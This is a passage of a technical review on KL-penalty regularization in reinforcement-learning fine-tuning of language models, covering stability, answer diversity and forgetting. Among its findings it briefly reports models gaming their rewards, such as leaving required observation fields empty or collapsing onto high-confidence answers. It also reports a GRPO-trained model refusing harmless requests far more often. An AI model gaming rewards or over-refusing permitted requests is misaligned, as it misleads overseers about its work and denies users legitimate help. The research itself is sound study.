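| 0.01 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 87.9 | 20.0 |

A small penalty helped on three of the four measures, and larger penalties lost most of the gain. The differences are modest, as the AndroidWorld scores of 25.2 and 21.7 per cent are only four tasks apart out of 115. A second pair of runs, without the paper's specialized supervised fine-tuning, makes the result more convincing. In those runs, β = 0.001 raised the share of tasks completed from 17.4 to 20.9 per cent and improved all three single-action scores.

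The penalty also seemed to make an agent's accuracy on recorded screens a better predictor of its success on complete tasks. Developers would like such a predictor because running complete tasks is slow. Across checkpoints trained with a penalty, the Pearson correlation between the two measures was 0.89 and the rank (Spearman) correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.63 and 0.53 without a penalty. However, the reported p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group. Even if the checkpoints are treated as independent, a difference in Pearson correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

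Yang and colleagues support the finding with a lower bound on the probability J that the agent completes a task:

J ≥ 1 − H C (1 − M − η)

H is the number of steps, M is the average probability of the demonstrated action on recorded screens, and η is the average probability of other valid actions. C is the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent visits a screen to how often that screen appears in the recordings. Suppose H is 20, C is 1, M is 0.70 and η is 0.29. The agent then makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, and the bound is 0.8. If training moves 0.2 of probability from other valid actions to the demonstrated one, measured accuracy rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but the bound stays at 0.8 because the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

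Keeping the KL at every screen at or below ε limits both sources of error. If the reference gives actions other than the demonstrated one an average probability of δ, then η is at most δ + √(ε/2). The corresponding limit on C is too loose to be useful. With 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and 40,000 equally common recorded screens, it allows C to increase by more than 100,000. The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, and a penalty with a small β doesn't guarantee a small KL. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect better prediction, but not an estimate of how much better.

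Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that training for video question answering collapsed easily at β = 0 but not at a much smaller β than those above, 0.0001. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, they used GRPO, with k3 in the loss, to train Qwen2-VL models to judge distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. Their evidence about collapse is one pair of curves showing how often responses followed the required format. The most accurate models answered directly instead of writing out observations or reasoning first, so they had no format reward. The curves therefore don't show whether those models also needed the penalty.

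The choice of k3 may explain how such a small β could matter, since k3's gradient in the loss can become extremely large. If a response is 10,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, the penalty raises its probability about as strongly as an advantage of 1 would, even at β = 0.0001. Liao and colleagues suggest instead that the nature of visual-spatial problems may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation. Their penalized models still exploited the reward, for example by leaving the space for observations empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses included extra formatting tags.

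In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty only for the early part of training. They trained Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, to translate questions into database queries. The model had up to eight turns to run queries, examine the results and repair mistakes. They lowered β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero, so that the policy would keep its entropy, and therefore its ability to explore, early in training. After that, they relied on the shape of the reward and on DAPO's wider clip, although the clip did little because they made only one pass over each batch.

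A temporary penalty is a sensible remedy if entropy falls mainly at the start. It would protect less against the collapses in TMax, which came after hundreds of steps.

### Why a weak reward makes the reference matter more

Two responses with the same reward have the same relative probability under the tilted distribution as under the reference model. When the reward separates fewer good responses from bad ones, the result therefore depends more on the probabilities the reference model already assigns them.

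Suppose on one screen the reference gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5, another valid action 0.3 and a mistake 0.2, and only the demonstrated action earns a reward of 1. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the other valid action is still 1.5 times as likely as the mistake. At β = 0, the objective doesn't depend on this ratio.

Training without a KL penalty can reduce the policy's preference for a valid alternative over a mistake. If each action has its own parameter, an ordinary policy-gradient step lowers the valid alternative's parameter by 0.15 times the learning rate and the mistake's by 0.10 times. Neither action is rewarded, and the alternative loses more because the policy tries it more often. This matters little on the same screen, where the demonstrated action soon dominates. It could matter on a new screen if the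 agent has become less likely to try a kind of action that would have worked there.

Yang and colleagues also dealt with the ambiguity directly by shrinking negative advantages when few sampled actions matched the demonstration. Adding this to KL-regularized training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its score on complete phone tasks from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent and on web tasks from 22.2 to 24.4 per cent.

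Random errors in the reward can also make the policy drift. If they move the log-odds between two responses up or down by 0.1 at each update, the typical drift after 400 updates without a penalty is 2 nats, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of updates. If a penalty also removes 1 per cent of the accumulated distance at each update, the typical drift levels off at about 0.7 nats. Errors from old samples or mismatched software can have the same effect, so a penalty toward the reference model can stabilize training even if the checker is perfect. A strong and consistent reward signal can outweigh this drift on its own, and the penalty then mostly limits useful changes.

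### Rewards from the model's own confidence

The reference helps much less if the reward favors collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. The reward came from testing the code in one run, and in the other four it came from a measure of the model's confidence in its response, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. All five runs used β = 0.

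By step 100, responses in the run with tested code still averaged about 5,300 tokens, while the average in the other four runs had fallen from about 7,300 to between 731 and 1,049. In those four, the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of entropy, had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.92 in the run with tested code. The run using one confidence measure briefly did well, reaching 16.6 per cent on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark at step 30, whereas the run with tested code took 100 steps to reach 15.4 per cent. The run using another confidence measure had fallen to 9.3 per cent by step 200. The model, problems and β were the same in all five runs, so the collapse came from the reward.

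A KL penalty of the usual size could only delay this outcome. Suppose the reward is the average log-probability per token, all responses have T tokens, and the penalty is also averaged over tokens, as in GRPO. The objective is then

J(π) = (1/T) { (1 − β) E_π[log π(y)] + β E_π[log π_ref(y)] }

If β is below 1, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response that is most likely under the reference. In the three-answer example, this is A, whose true reward is 0. The optimal policy spreads probability over several responses only if β is above 1. At β = 2, it is proportional to the square of the reference's probabilities, which gives 0.66 to A, 0.24 to B and 0.11 to C. Recipes for reasoning typically use a β of 0.05 or less, so the penalty would slow the collapse without changing its endpoint. Stopping training early would be a simpler way to preserve the initial gains.

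### What separates the cases

| Training | Reward | Tool use in training | Penalty compared with β = 0 | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Correct final answer | None | In the reward or the loss | Less stable, lower final performance |
| Shah and colleagues, CodeIO | Correct prediction about a program | None | k1 in the reward, β = 0.1 | Lower performance |
| Shah and colleagues, old samples | Correct puzzle solution | None | k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, β = 0.005 | Prevented instability |
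| Ivison and colleagues | Automated tests, many of them weak | Up to 64 calls | Small, value not given | Milder collapse, lower reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Match with one demonstrated action | One action at a time | β from 0.001 to 0.05 | Better on most tests at 0.001, little or no gain above that |
| Liao and colleagues | Format and accuracy | None | k3 in the loss, β = 0.0001 | Prevented collapse |

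The age of the samples is the best-tested explanation, because Shah and colleagues trained the same model on the same MATH problems and found that a KL penalty was necessary for stability only when the samples were old. They also tested the effect of the KL estimator directly by comparing k1 and k3.

Reward quality is a plausible explanation, but it has less direct support. Jin and colleagues changed the reward while keeping β at zero, and Yang and colleagues changed β while keeping an ambiguous reward. Neither study varied both, so they can't show whether the same penalty helps more when the reward is weaker. TMax doesn't fit the pattern neatly because its tests were weak and the penalty still lowered reward, although the reward was measured by those same tests.

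A KL penalty may be more useful when there are more tool-use turns, but this is conjecture. Instability grew with the number of turns in the TMax pilot experiments, but the researchers do not report whether the penalty's effect grew too. Training can also collapse without long interactions, as it did for the video models of Liao and colleagues, which answered in a single turn. A mismatch between the generating and training software does not fully explain the instability in TMax, because Qwen 3 8B was also unstable even though its two programs agreed closely without the 32-bit layer.

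The effect of the KL penalty shows no clear pattern with model size. The penalty helped models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in GUI-Libra, but those runs used different values of β, and the other comparisons differ in task and reward as well as size. Run length matters at least for detecting problems. A comparison that ended at step 200 would have missed most of the TMax collapses, and one that ended at step 30 would have made one of the confidence rewards look better than a reward based on testing the code.

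## Effects on the diversity of answers

A policy loses entropy when it stops giving wrong answers, so falling entropy alone doesn't show that it gives fewer good ones. Diversity among correct answers depends on how probability is spread across them, and a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure this. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer and one that varies among a thousand correct answers both score 1.

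### The limit as β falls to zero

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a KL penalty breaks this tie however small β is. Under the tilted distribution, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. As β approaches zero, wrong answers lose all their probability, and the distribution approaches

p*(y) = π_ref(y)/s if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

where s is the reference's probability of answering correctly. This limit is the reference conditioned on correctness, or the filtered reference.

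In Dymetman's example, the reference gives five answers probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the first three are correct. The total probability of a correct answer, s, is 0.5, so the filtered reference is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Its KL from the reference is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the lowest of any policy that is always correct. A policy that always gives the first answer has a KL of 2.30 nats. At β = 0.01, the filtered reference scores 0.993 and the single-answer policy scores 0.977. The filtered reference scores higher at any positive β, but the gap shrinks as β falls, and both score 1 at β = 0.

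The values of β in common use are already close to this limit. The tilted distribution is correct 90 per cent of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference is correct 10 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.45 if the reference is correct half the time. Because the same β gives different accuracies for different references, Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy first and calculating β from it. At β = 0.05, the tilted distribution is correct more than 99 per cent of the time even on a question that the reference answers correctly once in a million attempts.

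At this optimum, every correct answer is more likely than under the reference model. So if a trained model can no longer give a correct answer that the reference could, it has not reached the optimum for that question.

### How training can miss the limit

A developer cannot train the policy to minimize KL(π ‖ p*). Because p* gives wrong answers zero probability, this divergence is infinite for any policy that can produce a wrong answer, as language models can. The tilted distribution avoids this problem because it gives wrong answers nonzero probability at any positive β. The forward KL, KL(p* ‖ π), is also usable because it averages only over correct answers.

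The model may also be unable to represent the filtered reference. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five answers. One is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The other, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is correct 98 per cent of the time but nearly always gives the third answer. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064. If a model could represent only these two policies, the less varied one would be optimal for small β.

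Dymetman argues that a similar choice arises for language models. To repeat one memorized answer, a model only has to make one token likely at each position, whereas matching the filtered reference may require coordinated choices across the whole text. He calls the resulting collapse onto one answer a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy samples each token based only on the previous one, so the first token cannot directly affect the last. At β = 0.2, training put 97 per cent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 0, 0, 0 alone. Among policies of this kind, the one closest to the filtered reference in forward KL was far more varied, but it was correct only 39 per cent of the time, compared with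 35 per cent for the reference.

The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A policy of this kind that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, so some loss was unavoidable. But a policy that produces all three repeated sequences in the reference's proportions is as accurate as one that produces only 0, 0, 0, and has a lower KL. It therefore scores higher at every positive β, and the model can come arbitrarily close to it. The further reduction from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman found that an unrestricted model also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

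Ordinary policy gradients favor answers that are already common. Suppose each of the five answers has its own parameter and training follows the exact reward gradient in tiny steps, without a penalty. Each correct answer's parameter rises in proportion to its current probability, so the second answer gains the most. By the time the policy is 99 per cent accurate, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.04, 0.78 and 0.17, and with further training the second answer's probability approaches 1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same outcome for a model that first selects a reasoning strategy and then an answer. Without a penalty, the model collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A penalty would eventually restore the reference's proportions, but its strength is proportional to β, and a run may end long before that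 happens.

### Whether the direction of KL decides

The common explanation for lost diversity is that reverse KL is mode-seeking. This intuition comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out that a flexible enough distribution can match a two-peaked target exactly, whichever direction of KL is used to fit it. They therefore examine the optimal distribution, which they call multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. They conclude that whether the optimum is multimodal depends primarily on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities rather than on the direction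 of KL.

When correct answers have equal rewards, the formulas imply that the direction of the KL penalty changes the accuracy but not how those answers share the probability. In the five-answer example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives wrong answers 4.8 per cent of the time under forward KL and 0.005 per cent under reverse KL. Both penalties keep the three correct answers in the ratio 0.10 to 0.22 to 0.18.

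When answers have unequal rewards, β can determine which one dominates. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one had a reward of 1. The natural logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. With reverse KL, the two answers should be equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the policy favored the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

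The direction of the KL divergence still matters for answers that are slightly worse than the best. Suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001. Under reverse KL, the odds against the second are e^100 to 1, so it almost never appears. Under forward KL, they are about 200 to 1, so it appears at least once in 256 samples 72 per cent of the time. Both optima are concentrated, as GX-Chen and colleagues say, but only the forward-KL optimum produces the second answer in a practical number of samples. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), drops the word "primarily" and includes the type of regularizer among the factors that define the target.

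"Designed to mode collapse" is also strong wording for the case where correct answers receive equal reward. If the reference model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. The paper's definition doesn't count that policy as multimodal, but training toward it would not make the correct answers less varied than they are in the reference model.

In their simplest language-model experiment, training reduced diversity more than the optimum would. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularized runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original model's odds. It therefore cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, and even the runs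 that settled on 1 probably favored it more strongly than the optimum does.

Experiments on the direction of KL can also measure different things. Penalizing forward KL from the reference differs from minimizing forward KL from a target such as p*, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the penalized objective generally has no fixed target of that kind. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared penalties measured from the reference and found that reverse KL worked better. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did clearly better, but it measured divergence from a distribution derived from the current policy. The paper's explanation is that reverse KL forced the policy to imitate this rough guide too closely, while forward KL only stopped it from discarding plausible tokens.

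### Evidence from repeated sampling

Researchers usually use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to measure the range of problems a model can solve. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from over 99 to 50 per cent.

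Yue and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. The usual interpretation is that training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. ProRL is the main counterexample, since prolonged training reportedly improved pass@k at large k.

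Later results include both patterns. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 below the base model's, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. On CodeContests programming problems, pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code.

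They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Training may not have created those strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5 per cent of its responses has a 44 per cent chance of being absent from 16 samples.

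The theory explains how a model can lose solutions to new problems even if it keeps every correct strategy on its training problems. Suppose ten training problems are equally similar to a new one, algebra works on all ten, and enumeration works on six. As β approaches zero, only algebra, the strategy with the most support, survives on the new problem. If that problem requires enumeration, the model can no longer solve it with any number of samples. If it requires algebra and the base model rarely tried algebra, pass@k rises.

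At high values of k, a model can also pass by guessing if the checker tests only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Formal proofs avoid this problem because the checker verifies every step.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) included a direct test of the KL penalty in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. Two of their runs used the same version of GRPO, learning rate and batch size but different values of β.

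| Model | Solved with one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |

Training without the KL penalty raised the model's single-attempt accuracy by almost 15 points, but the model then solved 11 fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. The original model was already ahead at 16 attempts per problem. The penalty prevented this loss but reduced the gain in single-attempt accuracy by about two thirds. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the model trained with GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

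This is good evidence that a strong penalty can preserve solutions, though it comes from one model and one kind of task. The penalized model was still far from its theoretical optimum, the tilted distribution, which at β = 0.1 would solve a problem more than 99 per cent of the time even if the reference solved it only once in a hundred attempts. The penalty may therefore have helped by slowing the policy's movement, and the final scores do not show whether stopping the unpenalized run earlier would have worked as well.

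### Changing the target or the divergence

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum treats all good answers equally. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), selects the good answer z that is most likely under the reference and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

The extra term offsets the differences in the reference model's probabilities for the correct answers. In the five-answer example at β = 0.1, the rewards for the correct answers become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and the optimum gives them equal probabilities. In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

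They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended questions, using a learned reward model. On a second reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA produced an estimated 4.1 distinct answers per question with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, but a measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no improvement.

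Giving every accepted text equal probability is not always a good goal. Long texts vastly outnumber short ones, so most of the probability would go to long answers, many of them trivial variations on the same idea. MARA also removes the reference model's bias against unusual answers, so it promotes a rare wrong answer that the checker accepts as strongly as a rare correct one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability that the policy gives the outcome. Rare outcomes then receive larger rewards, which offsets their rarity. If the scaled reward is treated as a constant in the gradient, the optimal probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. For answers A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, regardless of the reference policy. A KL penalty is then no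 longer needed to prevent collapse and only pulls the policy toward the reference. The method suits searches for many good candidates better than tasks where B is just a worse answer than C.

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered reference as the target and change the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Apart from a cap on large values, each sampled answer earns

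(p*(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1

In Dymetman's example, the policy gives five answers probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01, and the first three answers are correct. At α = 0, the correct answers receive rewards of 3, 7.8 and −0.59, and the wrong answers receive −1. Training therefore discourages the overused third answer even though it is correct. At α = 0.999, all three correct answers receive almost exactly 0 and the wrong answers still receive −1, which is nearly the same as an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

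In the Lean experiment, the model trained with α = 0.25 solved 88.5 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, the most of any method tested, and improved on the original model's single-attempt accuracy. At α = 0.999, the model solved 81.5 per cent, with single-attempt accuracy similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Low values of α therefore preserved more solutions, but the advantage over GRPO with β = 0.1 was only three problems out of 200. GRPO trained directly to maximize pass@k solved 87.5 per cent, with almost no gain in single-attempt accuracy.

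Dymetman, a co-author of the α-DPG paper, also cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which forward KL and a related divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Kruszewski and colleagues do not know whether α works by changing the best policy the model can represent or the path that training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during a run to find out. If the final model kept more solutions than one trained at the high value throughout, the path would explain at least part of the effect.

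## Effects on earlier abilities and safety training

Training a model on mathematics can change how it writes code, follows instructions or responds to dangerous requests, because the same parameters produce all of these behaviors. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty against the reference model might protect earlier abilities and safety training, but to show that it does, a study would have to find that the policy moved away from the reference, that this caused harm, and that a penalty would have prevented the harm. Most studies establish only one or two of these points.

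### Forgetting without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs on these tasks used no KL penalty and a reward based only on success or failure. For each task, they trained many models with different settings, then looked for the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated abilities. The unrelated abilities for the language models included general knowledge, common sense and programming.

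As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost earlier abilities in reaching similar accuracy, most sharply in mathematics. These runs therefore did not need an explicit KL penalty to prevent forgetting. But the language-model runs made only one pass through the data, so the policy had much less time to drift than it would in a long reasoning run.

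To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit by naming any digit of the same parity (even or odd). The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and tested it on clothing. Many policies get every digit picture right. For example, a network that spreads its answers evenly over the five even digits is already right about every even picture. One of the supervised versions of the training labeled all of these pictures 0. Learning those labels would move the network ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats from its starting point in reverse KL, with no gain in accuracy.

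The forward KL from the original network, KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the digit task, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic fit across both training methods had an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

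Two further tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network and used it to label data for supervised training. This network forgot less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. They cannot yet explain why a larger KL on one task should damage another.

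### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the smaller KL. It is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current responses, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry questions and found that the difference came from on-policy training. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, trained on right and wrong answers from elsewhere, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

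Filtering a policy's own samples to keep only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that policy in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to the closest correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that each update moves the policy exactly to the filtered distribution, or that the errors across all updates have a finite sum. It also assumes that the family of policies has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

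Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller, and this changes the result. In Dymetman's five-answer example, training without a penalty reaches 99 per cent accuracy at a KL of 0.90 nats from the reference, whereas the closest policy with that accuracy is at 0.64. With more training, the policy concentrates on the second answer and the KL approaches 1.51. Supervised training on labels that always give the first answer would reach 99 per cent accuracy at 2.23 nats. On-policy training therefore stays fairly close to the reference, but not as close as it could, and the distance grows if training continues after accuracy levels off.

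### Training with β = 0.05 and β = 0

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty directly. Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were each trained on one task at a time, either following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving the Countdown number puzzle. The study then measured the average drop in score on five other tests, two of them on safety. After GRPO training on general knowledge with β = 0.05, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 14.6 points on that task and lost nothing on average on the other tests. After supervised training on a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on the task and lost an average of 38.5 on the others.

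Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) left the balance of gains and losses about the same, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's within-group comparison, also caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own samples, rather than the penalty, reduces forgetting. However, their runs were short, with two passes through the data, and a penalty has little effect while the policy is still close to the reference.

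They also measured the forward KL that Shenfeld and colleagues used. The table gives the average loss on other tests, in percentage points, with the KL on the training task in brackets.

| Model and training task | Supervised, the model's own correct answers | Supervised, a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
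| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row. But in four of the six rows, the supervised run with the larger KL forgot less than the one with the smaller KL. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 on Countdown, while a supervised run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge. Across all models, methods and tasks, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. This is much weaker than 0.96, but that figure came from a curve fitted to one toy task, and mixing tasks with such different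 KL scales would weaken any correlation.

The second column also complicates the argument of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the original model follow the filtered reference. Training toward that kind of distribution caused the least forgetting in the toy experiment, but training on these answers caused severe forgetting here, probably because the model never matched the distribution. Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, and a language model can learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. If a policy raised its accuracy from 10 to 99 per cent and otherwise kept the reference's proportions, its forward KL would be only 3.8 nats. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

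### A model of old and new skills

These results contradict the usual intuition that supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward KL, should preserve every mode, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL, should abandon some. Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simulation in which one bell curve represents an old skill and another a new one. When the policy was a single curve, it had to leave the old skill to reach the new one, and reverse KL lost slightly more of the overlap with the old skill than forward KL did (0.70 compared with 0.64). When the policy already had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new skill and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old skill and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new skill was far from anything the policy already did.

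Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved results of this kind for the same two-part model. Let w be the share of its output that the model gives to the old skill. If the two skills produce entirely different outputs, the part of the supervised loss on new data that depends on w is −log(1 − w). It is smallest at w = 0, so training removes the old skill even if the model performs both perfectly. For reverse KL from a target that gives the old skill a share a, the corresponding term is

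w log(w/a) + (1 − w) log[(1 − w)/(1 − a)]

which is smallest at w = a. When the skills overlap, reverse KL can also distort the old one, but this effect shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two clusters in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

This guarantee assumes that the target already includes the old skill, as the tilted distribution does. At β = 0, the objective has no such target, so the theorem does not explain why unpenalized runs forget so little. TTT-Discover, a recent method covered in the same analysis, can lose the old skill completely if its KL term is too weak.

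Sampling can cause forgetting even when the objective is right. If the old skill has fallen to 1 per cent of the output, a batch of 64 samples has a 53 per cent chance of containing no example of it, in which case the update uses only examples of the new skill. Replacing 5 per cent of the samples with stored examples of the old skill cuts that chance to 2 per cent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reweight the samples to keep the average gradient the same, and no weight exceeds 1.05.

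### Which trained behavior a penalty covers

The two-part model describes a single distribution of outputs, but most forgetting involves prompts that are absent from training. The penalty is averaged only over training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, a policy that stops refusing dangerous requests but matches the reference on mathematics incurs no penalty. The penalty can protect refusals only indirectly, depending on how the parameters link the two kinds of prompt. InstructGPT's developers added a loss on pretraining text partly because it restored lost abilities better than a larger β did.

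Including dangerous requests in training does little to preserve refusals if those requests are rare. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of prompts and the policy's refusal rate on them falls from 98 to 50 per cent. The KL on those prompts is at least 1.27 nats, but that minimum adds only 0.025 nats to the average over all prompts. At β = 0.05, the resulting penalty is 0.0013, so a gain of about 0.13 percentage points in overall accuracy would outweigh it.

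The KL penalty can preserve a behavior only if the reference model already has it. A pretrained model has had no safety training, so staying close to it does not teach a policy to refuse. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the penalty can also work against safety training. If every response in a GRPO group is unsafe, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still affect the policy. The penalty then pulls the policy towards a reference that also gives unsafe answers. If each response has a 2 per cent chance of being safe, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain only unsafe responses.

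The Beacon method applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, where the reference model's helpfulness is worth keeping. For harmful prompts, it uses written examples of safe responses. Ordinary GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent, while Beacon left it at 0.4 per cent. Beacon also changed the rewards and the selection of samples, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference came from limiting the penalty to harmless prompts.

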